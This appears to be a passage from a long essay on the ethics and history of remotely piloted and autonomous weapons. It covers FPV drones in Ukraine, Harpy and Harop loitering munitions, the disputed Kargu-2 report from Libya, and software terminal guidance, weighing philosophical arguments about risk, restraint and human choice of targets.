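The Switchblade closely follows Zworykin's plan, with a camera in its nose and a distant operator. The maker advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator abandon the attack late in the flight. Ukraine and Russia have built enormous numbers of a much cheaper version, the first-person-view (FPV) drone. This is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors and originally designed for racing, with an explosive charge attached. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera view and steers it by hand into a vehicle, a dugout or a person. Some newer models steer themselves over the last stretch,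 but on an ordinary FPV drone the pilot does all the aiming.

In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, roughly three times as many as in 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in an FPV unit on the Ukrainian side, wrote in *War on the Rocks* in June 2025 that his unit's drones hit the intended target in 43 per cent of sorties. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent if he counted missions the unit had to refuse because of weather, jamming or technical faults.

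These rates are similar to those of the kamikaze pilots, about a fifth of whom hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss. Ships and trucks are very different targets, so the similarity reveals little about accuracy, but it does show how much the pilot's survival changes the consequences of a miss. The journalist John Hersey, in a 1945 *Life* article that Kamikaze Images reproduces, gave the slogan of the Japanese suicide units as "For one man, one ship". An FPV pilot who misses a truck can launch another drone at it a few minutes later and can keep flying such attacks for months, though each flight takes his full attention.

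The one-for-one ratio also leaves out the people who help the pilot. An FPV crew commonly has two to four people. One flies, another may watch the feed from a separate reconnaissance drone and guide the pilot to the target, and someone has to prepare the explosive. Higher command often asks for a strike on something it has already seen, and the pilot then has to find it, confirm it and hit it. The big reusable American drones need far more people, with almost 200 involved in every Predator or Reaper combat air patrol, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Eyes in the Skies*. Most of them never choose a target, so the number of people behind a weapon is a poor guide to how much human judgement goes into a strike.

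Pilots who see their targets closely can still choose to attack civilians. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry reported that Russian drone pilots had systematically attacked civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, killing almost 150 people, and called the killings crimes against humanity. Some of the drones dropped grenades and others flew into their victims. The pilots could see through their cameras that they were following people on foot, on bicycles or in ambulances. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has complained that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human soldier, and the Kherson attacks are a good reason to take the complaint seriously.

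### Whether the attacker ought to be in danger

Some writers think the kamikaze pilot's death was terrible but belonged to a kind of fighting that remote weapons have corrupted. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American essayist Susan Sontag wrote that the word "cowardly" fitted people who kill from beyond the range of retaliation better than people willing to die in order to kill.

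The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou built a theory around this contrast in *Théorie du drone* (2013), with Zworykin's memorandum at its center. The geographer Derek Gregory explains the argument in Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 6*. Chamayou regards the television torpedo as an "anti-kamikaze", a weapon its inventor designed to do what the suicide pilot did without killing the pilot. In his account, the drone and the suicide attack therefore developed together, the first with an ethic of self-preservation and the second with an ethic of heroic sacrifice, and he finds both horrifying. He draws on Walter Benjamin, who in 1936 contrasted an ancient technology that culminated in human sacrifice with a modern one that culminated in remote-controlled aircraft. A sacrifice happens once, while an operator can repeat a remote attack without limit. Chamayou answers Western commentators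 who say that their side loves life, unlike the suicide bomber, by arguing that they mean their own lives.

He also thinks that killing without risk stops being combat. Gregory's *The individuation of warfare?* (Geographical Imaginations, 2013) summarises this part of the argument as a claim that war has shrunk to "man-hunting", the one-sided pursuit of individuals. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson draws a more exact comparison with suicide attacks. In combat as people usually imagine it, both sides risk their lives. Suicide bombers depart from that picture because they are certain to die, and drone operators depart from it because they do not risk death at all.

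Zworykin supports some of this, since he said his country could not ask its men to do what he believed the Japanese were doing. The cultural contrast is weaker, because Gusterson once interviewed a former American special-forces officer who had trained to carry a nuclear weapon behind enemy lines and expected to die when it went off. Whether the charge of hunting holds also depends on the war. Chamayou was writing about Predators and Reapers, which the United States used against people who had no means of reaching the crews. An FPV pilot in eastern Ukraine sits a few miles from an enemy who has the same weapon and is looking for him. "Hunting" does describe what happened in Kherson, but because of the people the pilots chose to chase, and the killings would have been as bad if the pilots had been in danger.

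Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, made a tighter argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), an essay that followed NATO's air war over Kosovo. He argued that soldiers may kill each other because each side threatens the other, which allows all of them to act in self-defence. This permission applies even though the enemy soldier is often a conscript who has done nothing to deserve death and may even oppose the war. If one side can kill without exposing anybody, its targets no longer threaten it, and the permission lapses. The fighting then resembles policing, and the police may use force only against people who have themselves done something wrong, so membership of an enemy army would no longer be enough to justify killing someone.

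The obvious reply is that a target may threaten somebody other than the attacker. A tank crew cannot hurt an FPV pilot six miles away, but it can kill the infantry in the trench in front of it, and most people accept that one may kill in defence of others. Kahn could answer that he was concerned with whole forces, and that in Kosovo almost nobody on NATO's side was in danger. His argument would then still apply to one-sided air campaigns, but it would give little reason to object to a remote weapon in a war where both armies are taking casualties. Even where the argument applies, it requires only mutual risk, not certain death, so the crew of an ordinary bomber under fire would satisfy it as well as a kamikaze pilot would.

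A related worry is that distance numbs the person who kills. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans, argued in 1972 that people who kill by machine from far away come to see their victims as "blips". But a remote operator with a camera may see more than a pilot overhead. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) cites research on British Reaper teams by Peter Lee, a former air force chaplain. Lee thinks the crew of a low-flying Tornado jet may be more emotionally disengaged than the Reaper crew. Hall watched his red cross on a five-inch screen and still could not forget it.

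### Risk for the sake of civilians

The American philosopher Michael Walzer makes a more practical demand in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, even at some risk to themselves, within limits. This revises the doctrine of double effect, which permits an attack that kills civilians if the attacker does not intend their deaths and the number is not out of proportion to the military gain. "Simply not to intend the death of civilians is too easy," Walzer wrote. NATO's bombing killed about 500 civilians in the Kosovo war, while NATO had no losses of its own. The military ethicist Martin Cook has pointed out that the bombing would have been more precise from lower altitudes, where the crews would have been in more danger.

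By this standard the kamikaze pilot earns no credit for dying, because his death improved the chance of hitting a ship but spared no civilians. The same is true of the Kaiten torpedo pilots, whom the Japanese navy sacrificed for what Olsthoorn judges to be a rather minimal gain in accuracy.

With a remotely flown weapon, taking care depends less on accepting danger. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft because nobody is on board, so its operator may get a better look. Olsthoorn says drones plainly fail Walzer's requirement to accept risk, and he thinks this counts against the requirement. A commander who sent a crewed plane to satisfy it might endanger the crew and the local population merely to prove his valour.

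Olsthoorn is probably right about the valour but too quick to find a failure. Walzer wrote that "if saving civilian lives means risking soldiers' lives", soldiers must take the risk. An operator who can protect civilians equally well from a safe place has not broken that rule. In a 2009 restatement, which Olsthoorn quotes in a note, Walzer dropped the mention of risk to soldiers and required attackers to protect civilians as best they can. The original condition can still apply to remote pilots. Suppose an FPV pilot's picture breaks up as the drone drops towards a house, and he could get a clear one by moving his antenna to an exposed rooftop. If he strikes on the bad picture because the roof is dangerous, Walzer could fault him even if courage has no value for its own sake.

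The philosopher Bradley Strawser reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Chamayou. Under his principle of unnecessary risk (2010), anyone who orders a person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that do not expose that person to potentially lethal danger, unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The protection must not interfere with the person's ability to act justly. Strawser concludes that commanders with a just cause have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft, since these offer such protection. Under the same principle, it would be wrong to order even a volunteer pilot to crash his plane if a television torpedo could do the job.

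The comparison depends on "other things being equal". As Olsthoorn says, states have used drones in places such as Pakistan and Yemen where they would not have sent crewed aircraft, and a drone strike there kills more civilians than no attack would. Removing the risk to the attacker can therefore lead to more attacks, and comparing one strike with another misses this effect. This seems the most serious objection to riskless weapons. But it is an objection to the governments that order more strikes, and putting a pilot back on board would be an odd way to restrain them.

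Olsthoorn himself holds that soldiers are defined less by their acceptance of risk than by their restraint in using violence. He takes the idea from the political theorist Neil Renic, and it fits the cases better than the alternatives do. The *Comfort*'s attacker gave his life and the Kherson pilots risked much less, but none of them showed restraint. The attacks were wrong because of the targets they chose, regardless of whether the attackers survived.

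### Separating safety from autonomy

With a remotely flown munition, a person still decides on each strike but does not die carrying it out. The comparison therefore helps test objections to autonomous weapons. Some people may oppose autonomous munitions because their users risk nothing, or because killing from safety is cowardly. These may be good objections, but they concern killing without risk, so they apply equally to a Reaper crew in Nevada. Anyone who holds them should also oppose cruise missiles and much of modern air power.

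The argument that weapons that are safe for their users make force too easy to use also applies to remotely flown drones, but it may apply more strongly to autonomous ones. An army with 4.5 million FPV drones still has to find and train pilots, and each pilot can fly only one drone at a time. Autonomous munitions would remove that limit. The added concern is that one person could order more strikes, and fixed-coordinate drones raise the same concern.

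Strawser's principle does not settle the matter in favour of autonomy either. FPV pilots do get killed, and a weapon that needed no pilot would protect them, so a commander might think he had a duty to use it. But Strawser allows such protection only if it leaves people able to act justly, and the two sides disagree about whether people can do so when nobody looks at the particular target.

An objection specifically to autonomy has to rest on the fact that an FPV pilot still looks at a particular truck or man and decides whether to attack. People made that decision carelessly or cruelly at Helgoland and Kherson, so the objection must also explain what is gained by leaving it to a person who may choose no better than a machine, or much worse.

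## The Harpy: choosing a class of target instead of a target

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that seeks out radars, and nobody chooses the particular one it hits. Israel developed the weapon after its 1982 war in Lebanon, in which decoy drones and radar-homing missiles had worked well against enemy air defences, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

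An air-defence battery needs radar to track aircraft, and the radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. The Harpy is an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead and a receiver that detects radar signals. According to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, its long flight time lets it search for missile sites that nobody has located yet, and so clear the way for crewed jets. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel.

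### From launch to impact

Before launch, the crew load a target profile, which for the Harpy is a set of radar frequencies, and set a search area using coordinates or a planned route. They may know of a radar in that area or only suspect one. The maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises that they need no prior intelligence about the target's location. At this stage the crew can still narrow the profile, shrink the area, find out what else is there, wait, or decide not to launch.

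The Harpy then flies to the area and circles for up to nine hours, listening for signals. In that time, an army can park a radar beside a school, or civilians can gather near a radar that was isolated at launch. Even if the launch crew found out, they could do nothing about it with the basic weapon. The Project on Ethical Autonomy (2015), a research programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, classes the Harpy as a weapon that its human controllers can neither monitor nor stop. Some users may have more control, because IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s for designating targets remotely. But IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), still advertises a "fully autonomous and independent" weapon that a crew can fire and forget.

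A match occurs when the receiver picks up a signal on one of the listed frequencies. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can also follow preset priorities. If it can't find the preferred target, it attacks a secondary one or ditches in a designated area. The crew wrote these rules, but with the basic weapon they don't learn that a match has occurred. A match shows only that something is transmitting on those frequencies, not who is standing next to the transmitter or what building it is on. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that a Harpy will destroy a radar whether it is on a school or on a military base.

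Finally, the munition dives at the radar. If the signal stops, the munition can break off and resume circling. The radar's operators can therefore still prevent the strike by switching the radar off, if they realise in time what is coming, but the people who launched the munition cannot stop the strike.

### Describing targets and listing them

Before a Harpy is launched, a person decides that radars of a certain kind in a certain area may be hit, but nobody chooses the particular radar. This resembles a kamikaze commander's order to sink carriers in a certain stretch of sea, except that the kamikaze pilot then picks which carrier to attack.

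Paul Scharre, who helped to shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares the Harpy with missiles that home in on radar, whose seekers may work in the same way. The Project on Ethical Autonomy calculates that one of these missiles, the American HARM, stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. An aircrew who fired it without a particular radar in mind would probably waste it, so they have to find their target first. The Harpy's operators don't have to, because it can fly for hours. Scharre concludes that the difference lies in how people intend to use the weapon and in "the decision in the mind of the human operator".

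If he is right, soldiers could use the same Harpy in either way. Suppose scouts are watching a radar on a hill, and the launch crew check that nothing else nearby transmits before setting a search area one kilometre wide around it. The crew have then chosen that particular radar. Fighter pilots do something similar when they fire at an aircraft beyond visual range with a missile that locks on after launch. The missile carries no data about the particular aircraft, but the pilot arranges the shot so that only his intended target will be in the seeker's view.

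A person can therefore choose a target by making it the only thing the weapon can find. This works for a small area and a short flight. When the area covers hundreds of square kilometres and the crew only suspect that radars are there, they can describe the kind of target the weapon may hit but could not list the individual targets. Whether they could make that list seems the best practical test of whether they have chosen targets or only a class of targets, though some cases fall in between, such as a crew who know of three radars and suspect a fourth.

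### The Harop and the second look

IAI's later Harop carries a camera and a two-way data link. It flies to a holding area and circles, and the operator uses the video to select a target and start the attack. Bode and Watts count four points at which a person has control: setting the holding area, redirecting the munition in flight, inspecting the target, and calling off the attack. According to SIPRI, the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, and an aborted munition circles again, destroys itself or, in some cases, returns to base. IAI's brochure, *HAROP* (2025), lists "avoiding collateral damage" as a benefit of having a person in control of the attack.

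Used this way, the Harop puts its operator in much the same position as the pilot of a first-person-view drone, except that he can wait for hours. He decides on each strike from fresh information. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops in Nagorno-Karabakh to hit six Armenian military targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with a person in control. Buses are usually civilian, and the operator probably needed some source besides the camera picture to know who was inside this one.

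SIPRI says the Harop also has a fully autonomous mode, apparently only for attacking air defences. Investigators therefore could not tell from the wreckage alone whether a person had chosen the target, and Bode and Watts warn that outsiders cannot verify which mode an army used.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A commander knows of one enemy radar in a valley and sends a munition like the Harpy to search the valley for two hours. Other emitters that match the target profile also switch on there, on average one every twenty hours. If these events are independent and the rate is steady, the expected number in two hours is 2/20 = 0.1. The chance of none is e^(−0.1), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), about 9.5 per cent.

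The chance of a wrongful strike may be lower than this figure, because the munition may hit the known radar before anything else switches on, or the other emitter may be a second enemy radar that the commander would be glad to destroy. It may also be higher, because the figure leaves out any unknown emitter that was already transmitting when the munition arrived.

Suppose, as a bad case, that the known radar stays silent, every other emitter is something the commander would want to spare, and the munition attacks whatever matches. Suppose also that an operator with a camera recognises four out of five of these mistakes in time. The chance that another emitter switches on within two hours is still 9.5 per cent, because watching the valley does not affect what people in it do. But emitters that the operator fails to recognise in time appear at a rate of only 0.01 an hour, so the chance of a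 mistaken attack in two hours falls to 1 − e^(−0.02), about 2 per cent.

| Length of search | Chance that another matching emitter switches on | Chance that at least one gets past the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes (a HARM's flight) | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 hours | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 9 hours (a Harpy's advertised endurance) | 36% | 8.6% |

A nine-hour search with the second look is almost as risky as a two-hour search without it. The commander can also reduce the risk by choosing a smaller area, since half the valley would contain about half the emitters if they are evenly spread.

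The operator would catch mistakes that are visible from the air, such as a radar on a school roof or a crowd around a lorry. He would miss people inside a building, an allied army's radar that looked just like the enemy's, and anything that changed in the last few seconds. Cloud or jamming could deprive him of the picture. Bad intelligence about who owns the radar would mislead him as easily as it misled the commander, and he might also wave the munition off a lawful target. The second look protects nobody if the person looking is willing to hit what he sees, as the pilot who dived on the *Comfort* very probably was.

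### Mines and torpedoes

Long before the Harpy, navies used sea mines, which sink ships that nobody picked out. The Project on Ethical Autonomy gives the usual reasons for leaving mines out of debates about autonomous weapons: they are simple and therefore predictable, they stay where they are, and the people who laid them know at least which area they mined. A Harpy's crew don't know which target it will hit or exactly where.

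A mine is worse in one respect, because it needs no fuel to stay active. At the rate in the invented example, a weapon active for six weeks would almost certainly meet something its users had not foreseen. People who lay mines therefore have to keep accurate records and stay in control of the area. Treaties restrict mines and torpedoes, partly because of what they may hit after their users lose control of them.

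The homing torpedo was less autonomous than it looks. Germany's Zaunkönig ("Wren") of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The United States had an air-dropped counterpart, the Mk-24 "Fido", which CNAS (2021) calls the first mass-produced American weapon with autonomous functions for engaging targets. But a submarine crew found a ship before firing a Wren at it, and relied on the microphones to correct their aim.

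A louder ship nearby might have drawn a Wren away from the ship its crew had aimed at, and it would then have sunk a ship nobody chose. That would have been a miss, but a Harpy that strikes a radar its crew had never heard of has worked as its designers intended. Horowitz notes that if homing counted as selecting a target, autonomous weapons would have existed since the Second World War. The difference between the Wren's miss and the Harpy's success is a reason not to count homing as selecting a target.

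Some naval weapons closely resemble the Harpy. An encapsulated torpedo mine waits in place until a ship passes, then releases a torpedo that tracks and attacks it. The United States has retired its own, but Russia and China still had one model, the PMK-2, in service in 2015. In the 1980s the United States also had a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which it withdrew in the 1990s. Like a kamikaze pilot, that missile searched the sea for a ship to crash into, but no person looked at the ship before the attack.

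### Why many people accept the Harpy

SIPRI expected most states and civil society experts to find most existing weapons with autonomous functions unproblematic in their current uses. The strongest reason in the Harpy's case is that an air-defence radar is a military object whoever is running it, so nobody has to judge its purpose at the time of the attack, as someone had to with the bus in Nagorno-Karabakh. The radar's signal also identifies it fairly well, since few things outside an air-defence network are likely to transmit in the same way. However, much depends on which signals the crew load, and the Harpy NG's receiver covers a wider range of frequencies than the original's.

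The surroundings can also reduce the risk to bystanders. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, a paper from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, recommends trying autonomous weapons first in ships' local defence and under water, where bystanders are relatively few. The same reasoning favours using a Harpy over a desert rather than a city. But this supports only certain uses of the Harpy, and nothing in the weapon prevents its owner from setting a search area over a suburb.

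Horowitz adds that a person still decides to launch the munition, presumably with enough information, and that the Harpy's program is too simple to be inherently unpredictable. He is right that the crew can predict how it will respond to a given signal. But they can't predict which signals it will meet, and that uncertainty caused all the risk in the invented example.

Describing the targets as military objects also leaves out the radar's crew, who may die in the attack. The crew are soldiers and generally lawful targets, so this is not a legal objection to the weapon, but it does mean that attacking only equipment can still kill people whom nobody chose to kill.

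### Why others think it crosses a line

A Harpy searching a wide area is an autonomous weapon under the definitions of the Red Cross and the Pentagon, and has been one for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) includes "Harpy-class loitering munitions" in a list of long-established weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. People still dispute whether this autonomy matters morally when the target is a radar.

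Bode and Watts think it does, partly because of the precedent. They argue that decades of fitting weapons with sensor-based targeting have lowered the standard of human control that armies treat as acceptable, without open debate. They want states to keep a direct, real-time human assessment of each targeting decision for loitering munitions, which would rule out the Harpy as IAI advertises it. But they also propose keeping autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas and using them only against objects that are military by nature, and a Harpy in open country could satisfy both conditions. These last two proposals mainly address the risk to civilians, so someone who cares only about that risk could accept the Harpy under strict limits. Such limits would not satisfy someone who thinks a person must choose each target, which is the concern behind the first proposal.

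Militaries have shown some reluctance to use such weapons. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (CNAS, 2014), Scharre found it curious that the Harpy was the only weapon of its kind in use, although the technology was decades old. Britain, Germany and the United States had all started similar projects and cancelled them. SIPRI attributes the cancellations to cost, technical trouble and controversy over autonomous targeting, and reports that the US Air Force did not want a weapon it could not control at all times. That could reflect moral concern or just a commander's dislike of losing control. But Taiwan has since developed a near-copy of the Harpy, the Chien Hsiang, and in 2022 planned to have 104 by 2025.

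*Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the Mini Harpy as an example of the drift towards lethal autonomous weapons. This smaller munition has both a radar receiver and a camera. According to the defence publisher Janes, IAI said when it announced the weapon in 2019 that operators could stop an attack at any stage. Watts and Bode cite a report that it attacks radars autonomously but needs a person's guidance when it uses the camera. However, IAI's brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types". This may be a sales exaggeration. If it is accurate, the argument from narrow signals no longer covers the weapon, since a lorry carrying soldiers can look the same from the air as one carrying flour.

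## Image-recognition munitions in Libya and Ukraine

A munition can find a radar by its transmissions, but soldiers and lorries may not transmit, so a munition that searches for them with a camera needs software to classify what appears in the picture. The best-known weapon of this kind is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition. Two paragraphs of a United Nations report do not establish that the Kargu-2 hunted down and killed a person on its own in Libya in 2020, though many people believe, because of those paragraphs, that it was the first weapon with artificial intelligence to do so.

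More evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies use munitions whose software steers the last part of the flight. A human operator has usually picked the target by then, but it is often unclear how well the operator could see it and what the software did after the operator lost the video feed.

### What the UN Panel reported about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor aircraft that one soldier can operate. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo for the Security Council, listed Turkey as responsible for sending it to the forces of the Government of National Accord in Tripoli. On 27 March 2020, that government announced an offensive against the forces of its rival, Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that his supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM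 Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. It added that these autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...".

Because the Panel wrote "or", its account does not establish which weapon hit which convoy. The armed drones included the Bayraktar TB2, a reusable aircraft that a crew flies by remote control. In the sentence about programming, the Panel describes what the munitions could do without a link. It does not report that the link was absent during any particular strike, or rule out that an operator marked a target before the link ended. "Remotely engaged" suggests a human operator, though the Panel may only have meant that the attacks came from a distance.

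The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. It gave no footnote for the claim about programming, and the only supporting reference nearby is a one-page infographic about the weapon. It identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, but soldiers may have used the weapon before the Panel learned of it. The Panel's job was to trace arms shipments, so it mattered little how anyone chose targets. Its list of shipments also includes an Israeli Harpy, a much clearer example of an autonomous weapon, which attracted far less interest.

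It is just as uncertain whether anybody died. The Panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", and James Vincent, writing in The Verge in June 2021, took these to be Haftar's troops. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the Red Cross website, reprints his article beside the Panel's text. In that text, the casualties seem to be Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though some of their crews may also have died. But the Panel attributes the casualties to drones and autonomous weapons together, and the government side was also firing howitzers and rockets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that this makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one system.

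The Panel alleged that one side used a weapon that could attack without a link to its operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 ever selected a person on its own, or that anyone died in such an attack.

### How the allegation became a fact

Journalists noticed the report at the end of May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers, but that the experts implied it probably had. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first writers to draw attention to the passage, told Vincent that it "heavily implies" the weapons used machine learning in the attack. McDonald answered that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was".

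Other accounts left out this uncertainty. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described a strike on a column of retreating soldiers, although the Panel had described a campaign and no single incident. Military Africa, a defence news site, later wrote that the drone had "hunted down" and killed a human target without instructions, which the Panel's text does not support.

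The Turkish denials don't settle the matter either. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that the Turkish armed forces issue the final order through a mechanism "far from any ambiguity". Such a procedure could exist whether or not the munition can find its own targets, since a commander might give a clear final order to launch a munition that then searches for a target on its own.

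Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thinks the argument about whether a robot had killed for the first time is misguided from a humanitarian point of view. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he proposes asking whether the drones could operate within the law of war and whether their users employed them lawfully. Those questions may well matter more to the people in the convoys, but someone who believes that a person must choose each target also needs to know whether a person chose the targets in this case.

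### How the maker's account changed

Before the UN report appeared, STM, which makes the Kargu-2, advertised that the weapon had "both autonomous and manual modes" and used deep-learning algorithms, according to Bode and Watts. Vincent found a similar claim that onboard software could respond to "stationary or mobile targets", giving a vehicle and a person as examples. After the report, STM insisted that a person carries out the strike. EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, stressed an operator's role in pressing a button.

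STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, an undated brochure, takes the later position, stating that the strike is "fully performed by the operator, in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". But it also lists an automatic target recognition system among the Kargu's features, and a radio-seeking attachment that works with the Kargu and offers "Automatic Target Selection". A software package called KERKES lets STM's aircraft carry out missions when radio communication is impossible. These features are compatible with a person making the final choice, since recognition software may only draw boxes on an operator's screen, but an attack without an operator would also need them.

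STM's brochure also applies the phrase "man in the loop" to another of its aircraft, the Boyga, because the user selects a target on the screen and image-processing software then follows it. If STM means the same thing when it describes the Kargu, the operator's role could end once he has marked the target.

In July 2025 STM (2025) released footage of six Kargus attacking together. According to the company, the aircraft detected a mock vehicle and a mock group of personnel, and the swarm then split automatically, with three aircraft carrying anti-personnel warheads diving at the personnel and three carrying armour-piercing warheads diving at the vehicle. STM wrote that each aircraft was "capable of making its own decisions" without a central command unit. It called the targets "designated" but did not say who had designated them. Such demonstrations call for some scepticism because many of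 the swarms that companies advertise are remote-controlled or preprogrammed, as Bode and Watts note from earlier research by Daan Kayser.

STM's *KARGU*, another undated brochure, describes a version with a radio seeker that can "autonomously detect" transmitters, including the controllers of enemy drones, but attacks them under human control. A mode that needs no link to the operator might be useful because, according to the specifications, the link reaches at most 10 kilometres, while a Kargu cruising at 72 kilometres an hour could fly 36 kilometres in its 30 minutes of endurance.

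STM may have exaggerated the weapon's autonomy when marketing it to buyers, or understated it when responding to critics. The change in wording does not show that the weapon changed, and neither description is evidence of how soldiers used it in Libya in 2020.

### A person marks the target and the software follows it

In Ukraine, jamming made terminal guidance attractive. A small drone tends to lose its radio link as it descends towards its target, because hills and buildings block the signal and enemy jammers are close by. The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view drone then loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, while still needing it to steer.

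With terminal guidance, the pilot places a box around the target while he can still see it. The software stores the pattern inside the box, such as the shape of a truck against a field. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the closest match, moves the box there, and adjusts the controls to keep the box in the centre of the picture. The simplest trackers do not identify the object and will follow a haystack in the same way as a truck. More elaborate ones also classify the object, which helps them find it again if it passes behind a tree.

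Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her figures are estimates from people close to the programmes, and nobody has published a controlled comparison. Even if they are optimistic, they explain the demand for this guidance. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

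C. J. Chivers described one such attack in The New York Times Magazine at the end of 2025. A Ukrainian crew had reason to think a Russian drone team was hiding in warehouses near the border, where jamming had defeated earlier drones. The crew chose the building, and the software flew the drone for the last stretch.

The best-known Russian example is the Lancet, a loitering munition with a camera in its nose. Its operator usually attacks a target that a separate reconnaissance drone has found. Footage that Russian channels posted from late 2023 shows a message on the operator's screen that the munition has locked on to its target. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 munitions in 2023 and found references to artificial intelligence for only two of them, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

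When a person marks the target and the software only follows it, that person has decided on the strike. Defenders of terminal guidance say it carries out a human choice, as a guided missile does, and the comparison is a good one. The gunner of an American Javelin anti-tank missile puts a box around a tank, waits for the seeker to lock on, and then fires. The missile steers itself while he takes cover, but few people say the missile chose the tank. The Pentagon's directive classes both weapons as semi-autonomous.

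The comparison is limited because it assumes that the operator knew what he was marking. A drone pilot a kilometre from his target may see only a warm smudge on a thermal camera. Whether choosing to hit it counts as a decision about a soldier or a farmer depends on what else he knows. In the attack that Chivers described, the crew's reasons for thinking the building was occupied mattered more than the accuracy of the lock. The comparison also assumes that the software keeps following the same object.

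### When the link fails after the choice

Suppose a pilot marks a lorry and immediately loses his link. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and the target keeps moving across its path. The table gives the time until impact and how far the target could travel in that time. For simplicity, it leaves out the extra distance the drone flies in the chase.

| Distance when the link fails | Time to impact | A man walking at 5 km/h moves | A lorry driving at 40 km/h moves |
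|---|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 25 metres | 200 metres |
| 1 kilometre | 36 seconds | 50 metres | 400 metres |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 100 metres | 800 metres |

A kamikaze pilot's final dive took about ten seconds, and he could see the ship throughout.

If the lorry drives on and the software follows it, the pilot's choice of target still holds, since he chose the lorry and not the patch of road. But his judgement about the surroundings may no longer hold, because a lorry that was alone on a track when he marked it can be in a village street 36 seconds later, where nobody has decided to hit it.

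The software may also move the box to the wrong lorry when two similar vehicles pass each other, or when the first goes under some trees and the second comes out. The drone then destroys something nobody chose. If the designers meant the tracker to stay on the original lorry, this is a miss, like that of a homing torpedo drawn away by a louder ship. But if they wrote the software to search for a replacement whenever it loses its target, a drone that finds one has worked as intended, and the pilot's decision about the first lorry does not cover the second. The two drones would behave identically until they lost the target, so what matters is whether they are programmed to then break off, fly on to the last known position, or look for another target.

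Surrender is harder still for the software to handle, because it may track the right person and miss that he is surrendering. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew spared him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone to Ukrainian lines, The Wall Street Journal reported. They could do this because they could see him. If they had marked him as a target and then lost the link, the software would have had to recognise his gesture, which a simple tracker cannot do.

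Nasu raises the same difficulty about the retreating Libyan troops. He suggests that weapon-detection software might treat a dropped rifle as a sign of surrender, but grants that this fails when a man cannot get rid of his weapon. He also grants that image processing may miss that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries. A pilot watching through a poor camera could miss these things too, but he could at least hesitate over something odd that no programmer had foreseen.

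Nobody can recall a bullet or a shell once it is fired, so a link failure two seconds before impact seems no worse than an ordinary shot. After a minute without the link, the pilot's information is old. His choice then looks more like that of a planner who enters coordinates and hopes nothing changes, though there is no sharp boundary between the two cases.

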